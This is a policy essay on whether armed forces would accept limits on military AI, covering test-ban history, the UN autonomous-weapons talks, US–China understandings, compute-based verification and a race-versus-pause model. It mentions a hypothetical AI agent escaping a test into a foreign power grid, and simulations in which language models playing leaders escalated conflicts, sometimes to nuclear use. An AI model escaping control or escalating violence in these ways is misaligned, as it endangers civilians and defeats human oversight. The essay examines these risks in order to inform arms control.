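The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have ended underground tests too. President Clinton offered the laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for supercomputers and experiments that would let them check the weapons without exploding them. He also said he would consider withdrawing from the treaty if the laboratories could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to deterrence. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. But the laboratory directors told senators in October 1999 that they could not guarantee the new methods would work, and the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Many Republican senators also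 doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, and they had little wish to give Clinton a victory.

A president can therefore lose the vote even with the generals' support. He can also pay for support he doesn't get, since the laboratories kept their new programme after the treaty failed. The United States still did no testing for the next 25 years, so the money helped to prevent tests even without ratification.

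For AI, it matters what a government offers in return for military consent. If Congress won the Pentagon's support for a pause in training by building it larger data centres, the Pentagon could train bigger models after the pause than before it. Money to repair networks or test existing systems would also help the armed forces but would do much less to speed up the next race.

### How AI rules leave armed forces out

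Governments have found it easier to regulate AI when they exempt their armed forces. The European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems regardless of who operates them, so the exemption also covers private contractors. If someone later uses such a system for civilian work, the Act applies. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must follow the Act's rules for that model, even if it sells a separate version to an army.

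The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. It does not cover national defence, and members do not have to apply it when they use AI to protect national security.

The Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence since 1949, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members, so neither exemption shows that militaries defeated a proposal to regulate them. Even so, a company using AI to screen job applicants in Europe faces stricter rules under the AI Act than an army using it to choose targets, although the laws of war still bind the army.

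### The UN talks and the military AI summits

The main attempt to fill this gap concerns autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols cover blinding lasers, mines and incendiary weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of possible rules, but not on whether they should be binding.

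At the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol.

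The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark told the Associated Press that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The outcome does go further than that of the previous review conference, in 2021, which sent the subject back to the experts. Russia and the United States resisted binding rules then too, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

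The opposition of leading military powers fits the hypothesis, but Ukraine's position fits it less well. Few armies have used AI in combat as much as Ukraine's, yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. A country under attack may want these weapons and also want limits on how its enemy uses them.

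Supporters could go around the consensus rule, as opponents of landmines did. Only 14 countries backed a ban on antipersonnel mines at the convention's 1995 conference. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but members have destroyed more than 53 million mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had given up mines when they didn't expect to need them, but announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty because Russia had come to look more threatening.

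A separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI has produced more modest, non-binding texts, but even these have lost support. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries supported a fuller document in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, and both the United States and China declined.

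### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have made a little more progress with each other. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed on a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them.

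A warning channel could prevent a war that starts by mistake. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, American officials could tell China it was an accident and help stop the agent. This would be much harder if the agent were a secret military tool, because a useful warning would have to explain how it worked. China might also suspect a deliberate attack. The channel is therefore likely to work better for commercial incidents than for military ones.

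Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

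In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that it appeared in a White House statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The 2026 understanding covers far more, but the public has only one side's spoken description of it.

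A spoken promise can still restrain states, if Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal form matters little. Its vagueness is a bigger problem than its form, because nobody has defined a "major" action or said what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who accepts a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour could count as involved. Kitsch Liao, a China expert at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

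Commanders have their own reasons to want a person in charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases most of them used violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar behaviour. Both militaries would therefore mostly want a person in charge even without the understanding, which makes it easier to keep but limits what it can achieve.

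The agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions does not limit the pace of AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

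### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can check a missile treaty by taking physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can tell a banned AI model from an allowed one in this way, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and reliably tell what it will do.

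Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval can depend only on its software, which an army could change on thousands of drones after the inspectors left. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily tell whether a person had approved a particular strike, so they have no good way to verify what Bessent described.

Verification is unusual even for physical weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements that require it, but finds only two major ones outside the nuclear field since the Second World War. One covers chemical weapons, and the other, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

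Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small, autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they use. They could also set rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, since the other crew would notice a violation. But banning a whole class of weapons would require armed forces to give up much more than autonomy, and Ukraine and Russia are very unlikely to give up cheap drones.

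Computing hardware is the most promising thing to monitor, at least for large training runs. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish a run of that size in 90 days. A site that large uses as much electricity as a town, so it would be hard to hide. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need about eight years for the same run.

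Satellites can't show whether a site is training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would need another way to check. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether the log matched the records from a sample of chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Other researchers have proposed making chips report their location, and limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the groups could answer users' questions but not train a large model together.

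These methods have technical weaknesses. If better techniques cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 32,000 to about 3,600 in two years and 1,200 in three, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. Tracking chips also gets harder as China builds its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American H200 chips they were allowed to buy, although he thought their own technology was years behind.

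Military secrecy is another obstacle, because an inspector who learns how a model works may also learn how to defeat it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends "structured transparency", in which each side proves a specific fact, such as a model's score on an agreed test, without revealing the model. That could work for a commercial laboratory, but the Pentagon's planned data centres for classified work would be much harder to open to inspectors, and so would the Chinese military's. If inspectors could enter only commercial sites, governments would have a reason to move their most dangerous training to military ones.

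### Banning uses or limiting development

Governments could forbid particular military uses of AI or limit how powerful AI becomes. The table compares some possible agreements.

| Agreement | What armed forces would give up | How well a rival could check | Effect on racing between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to design biological weapons | Very little | Poorly | Almost none |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Little, while the terms stay vague | Hardly at all | Almost none |
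| No attack agents that copy themselves | A tool the US Army is trying to build | Poorly, until one spreads | Small, because developers could still train stronger models for other customers |
| A ceiling on the computing used for training | Future improvements in every use of frontier AI, but none of today's tools | Fairly well, if inspectors can enter military sites | Large, until better methods make the ceiling too high |

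A narrow ban requires armed forces to give up less, and it can still save lives. A ban on self-copying attack agents would protect hospitals and water companies whose networks an agent might pass through on the way to its target. It would not stop companies from racing to build the general models that make such agents possible. A ceiling on training would directly slow that race, but armed forces would have to give up improvements in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning all at once.

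States could still agree to a ceiling. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause until they can build it safely. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both states. Pausing can be in each state's own interest if that catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning.

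In a simplified example, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state and a rival's safe victory is worth 0. If two equally capable states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, so its expected value is 0.5. Suppose a state that races alone wins 90% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. It then has a 76.5% chance of a safe victory and a 13.5% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone has a higher expected value than a mutual pause unless a catastrophe is at least about twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

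Above that level, each state prefers to pause if the other does too. But if it expects the other to race, it will also race unless a catastrophe is more than about 20 times as bad as victory is good. Between these two levels, a verified agreement could change what both states do. Below the lower level, at least one state would rather cheat, and inspectors could detect the cheating but not prevent it.

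The figures are invented, and the model treats each state as having a single set of interests. Armed forces would probably see defeat by a rival as worse than a finance ministry would, and they may consider loss of control less likely. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people take the danger of catastrophe more seriously than before. This is weak evidence of what the people who would have to approve an agreement think, since officials who acknowledge the risks of AI still insist on staying ahead. The model also includes cases in which the leading state wants to pause but the trailing state does not, which is close to what American officials fear about China.

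Narrow agreements could make a broader one easier to reach by making it less frightening to lose the race. In the example, suppose the United States and China agreed not to use AI against each other's nuclear forces, and each could protect its own forces well enough to trust the other's promise. A rival's safe victory might then be worth 0.3 instead of 0, because the loser could still defend itself. For pausing together to beat racing alone, a catastrophe would then have to be only slightly worse than victory is good, instead of twice as bad. Both militaries would have to give up targets they may badly want, but they would keep their existing models and have less reason to insist on the next one.
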